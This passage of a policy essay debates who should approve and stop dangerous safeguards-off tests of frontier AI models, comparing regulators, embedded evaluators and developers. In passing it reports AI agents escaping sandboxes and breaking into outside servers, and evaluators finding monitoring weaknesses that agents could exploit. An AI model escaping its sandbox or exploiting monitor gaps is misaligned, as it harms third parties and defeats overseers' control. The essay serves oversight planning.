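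These principles require testing, but they do not require separate approval for a dangerous test. If the two-week exploration counted as internal use, the developer would have to assess it first and the agency could block it. Otherwise, the developer could run it freely to produce the evidence the agency needed. A law based on these principles should therefore define safeguards-off testing as internal use.

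With staged testing, the agency could see the results of tests that give the model no tools before deciding whether to allow the exploration. It would sign off on the limits and could order the developer to stop the run at any time. The developer's own staff could still stop it without asking permission.

Amodei also wants a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help build its successors. Anthropic already applies a 14-day version to its own models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The two-week exploration would fit into such a period, since engineers would learn more about the model before relying on it. But both versions exempt safety work, and a developer could describe almost any capability test that way. A test exempted from the waiting period should still have to follow containment rules.

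An international authority would be less directly involved in individual tests. Belfield proposes an agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to check that each country regulates its developers properly. Countries that failed this check could not import advanced chips. National regulators would still handle the two-week request. He expects such institutions to take years or decades to build.

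*Coordinated Pausing*, an older proposal, is more useful for deciding who may restart work. Developers would pause when a model failed certain tests and resume only when it met agreed safety thresholds. In one version, a single auditor would test several developers' models, and all the developers would pause if any model failed. In another, the law would require the tests and the pause. Under both versions, the developer would no longer have full control over the decision to resume, but neither version would control the test that revealed the danger.

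Some politicians consider even a powerful regulator too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to permanently ban "superintelligent" AI, which would leave an outside approver no decision to make about such models.

| Proposal | Who signs for the two weeks? | On what evidence? | Within what limits? | Who can stop the run? |
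|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public records | A named manager at the company | The team's plan and an independent challenge to it | Those the company chooses | The company. Under a later contract, also a supervisor if agents leave the sandbox |
| Embedded evaluators | The company | Its internal evidence, much of which evaluators can also see | Those the company chooses | The company. Evaluators can warn and publish |
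| Approval before training | The regulator, if the test is part of the training application | A safety case based on forecasts | Those in the application | The company, and the regulator if the developer breaks the conditions |
| Licensing agency | The agency, if the law treats the test as internal use | A risk assessment and the results of safer tests | Those the agency accepts | The company or the agency |

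### The case for leaving approval with developers

Sriram Krishnan, then an outgoing White House adviser on AI, argued against a licensing agency in July 2026. According to Mowshowitz in *AI #176 Part 2*, Krishnan argued that a central agency would slow AI progress, because companies would need lawyers before they could release a model, and that it would let the government choose which companies succeed. Mowshowitz replies that the White House was already using emergency powers to hold back advanced models, so companies needed government approval anyway, without clear rules.

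Krishnan's argument is stronger for releases than for dangerous tests, because a slow release review keeps a useful product from millions of people, while a slow test review mostly inconveniences one research team. Developers know their models and sandboxes best and can correct a mistake the same day, but these advantages did not prevent OpenAI's July incident.

Townhall's *Dario Amodei Wants His Woke Globalist Friends to Police AI* (2026), a conservative opinion column, favors enforcing existing laws against fraud and other familiar harms as they arise. That may work for harms that courts can compensate, but it does little about a test that could cause irreparable harm. Existing law also may not require a company to report a break-in at someone else's server.

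### Whether outsiders know enough

An approver who does not understand the sandbox will either approve every proposal or refuse every proposal. But outsiders can learn a developer's systems fairly quickly. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a three-week trial in July and August in which one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring that agents could have exploited.

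In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says of METR's team at Anthropic, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with the company's documents, and notes that large banks have whole teams of examiners.

That is a good argument against relying on six people to judge a whole company. Approving the two-week exploration is a much smaller job, because the approver has to study one sandbox, try to get out of it and check that the stop works. A practice stop is also hard to fake, whereas a company can write a risk assessment to please its reader. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz doubts that a law could stop companies from doing this, and points out that Anthropic already has one safety framework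 for California's law and another as its main policy.

### Delay and leaks

In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan note that slowing AI might delay benefits, including new medical treatments. They favour preparing now with measures that would do little harm if the danger turned out to be exaggerated.

A developer that explored four new models a year would need four approvals for open-ended exploration, and could request each one while still building the sandbox. By comparison, Anthropic chose to delay training its next model by at least six weeks. The approver should have a deadline, perhaps a week, and be required to explain any refusal in writing. If the approver misses the deadline, the test should wait, because automatic approval would let an overloaded agency pass tests it had not reviewed.

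Safety researchers have the strongest objection to approval delays, because they often need to run dangerous tests to develop better protections. An approver could review their requests first and reuse earlier approvals for similar work. But safety researchers should not be exempt from approval, because their good intentions do not make a sandbox more secure.

Developers also fear that outsiders will pass secrets to competitors. CNA reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Supervision and limits on sharing can reduce the risk of leaks. In the summer trial at OpenAI, staff accompanied the two researchers, who used company computers that never left the building. At Anthropic, METR's embedded team cannot share its work even with METR colleagues who collaborate with the company on other projects.

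Too much secrecy would defeat the purpose of outside approval. METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary, and could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. An approver can accept more secrecy about the model than about the decision. The approver needs the sandbox design, the monitoring plan and earlier test results to judge the two-week exploration, but rarely needs the details of how the company trained the model. The public needs to know who approved the run and whether anyone stopped it, but not the sandbox design, which would help an attacker.

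### Capture by the largest companies

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei talks at length about aligning AI but never addresses how to align the officials who would control it. According to Freedom Bunker, he predicts that large companies with many lawyers would write the rules and shut out everyone else.

One reason to worry is that Anthropic and OpenAI already choose their own evaluators. Another is a draft bill that Anthropic sent to Congress. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz relays criticism that the bill would override parts of state law and make it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous model. Amodei takes a better position in his November essay, that states should be free in most areas to go further than federal law.

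Evaluators may also be too close to the people they check. Townhall cites personal and professional ties between METR's leaders and Anthropic's circle as a possible conflict of interest, which METR denies. The field is small, so some connections are hard to avoid. A shared fund, with an independent body choosing the evaluators, would at least stop a developer from picking a friendly one. Rosenbacke and colleagues would add fixed terms for supervisors and a waiting period before they could take a job at the company.

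The usual protection for small companies is an exemption. Amodei points to the revenue thresholds in California's and New York's laws. Lawfare notes that start-ups dispute whether such exemptions spare them the burden. For dangerous tests, revenue is also the wrong measure, because a small company's agent can break into a hospital's computer systems as easily as a large company's can. A better rule would apply to any test that combines a highly capable model, tools and disabled safeguards. Small developers could then use a shared test site that an approver had already checked, instead of paying for their own.

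### Work that moves abroad

A developer that is refused approval might run the test in another country. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that a contract could not prevent this. They suggest that investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers make supervision a condition of doing business with a developer. This might work on a company that needs all of them, but only if its competitors' investors and customers require it too.

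Belfield's plan depends on large training runs being hard to move, since they need enormous data centres and chips from very few suppliers. A finished model is much easier to move than the data centre that trained it, and two weeks of exploration might need only a modest number of rented chips. Rules for tests should therefore apply to a company wherever it runs them, including through a subsidiary or a foreign evaluator. Sending an unreleased model abroad to avoid a review would also expose its weights to theft, so the company has its own reason to keep the model at home.

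A rule requiring outside approval for the riskiest tests would not bind foreign competitors. Amodei opposes a unilateral pause because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he would combine domestic rules with controls on chip exports. But the approval rule would delay developers far less than a pause, so it would give competitors much less of an advantage.

Governments could eventually agree to check each other's developers. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to let each other's inspectors visit their missile sites. But a two-week test on rented computers would be much harder to find than the missiles those inspectors could count.
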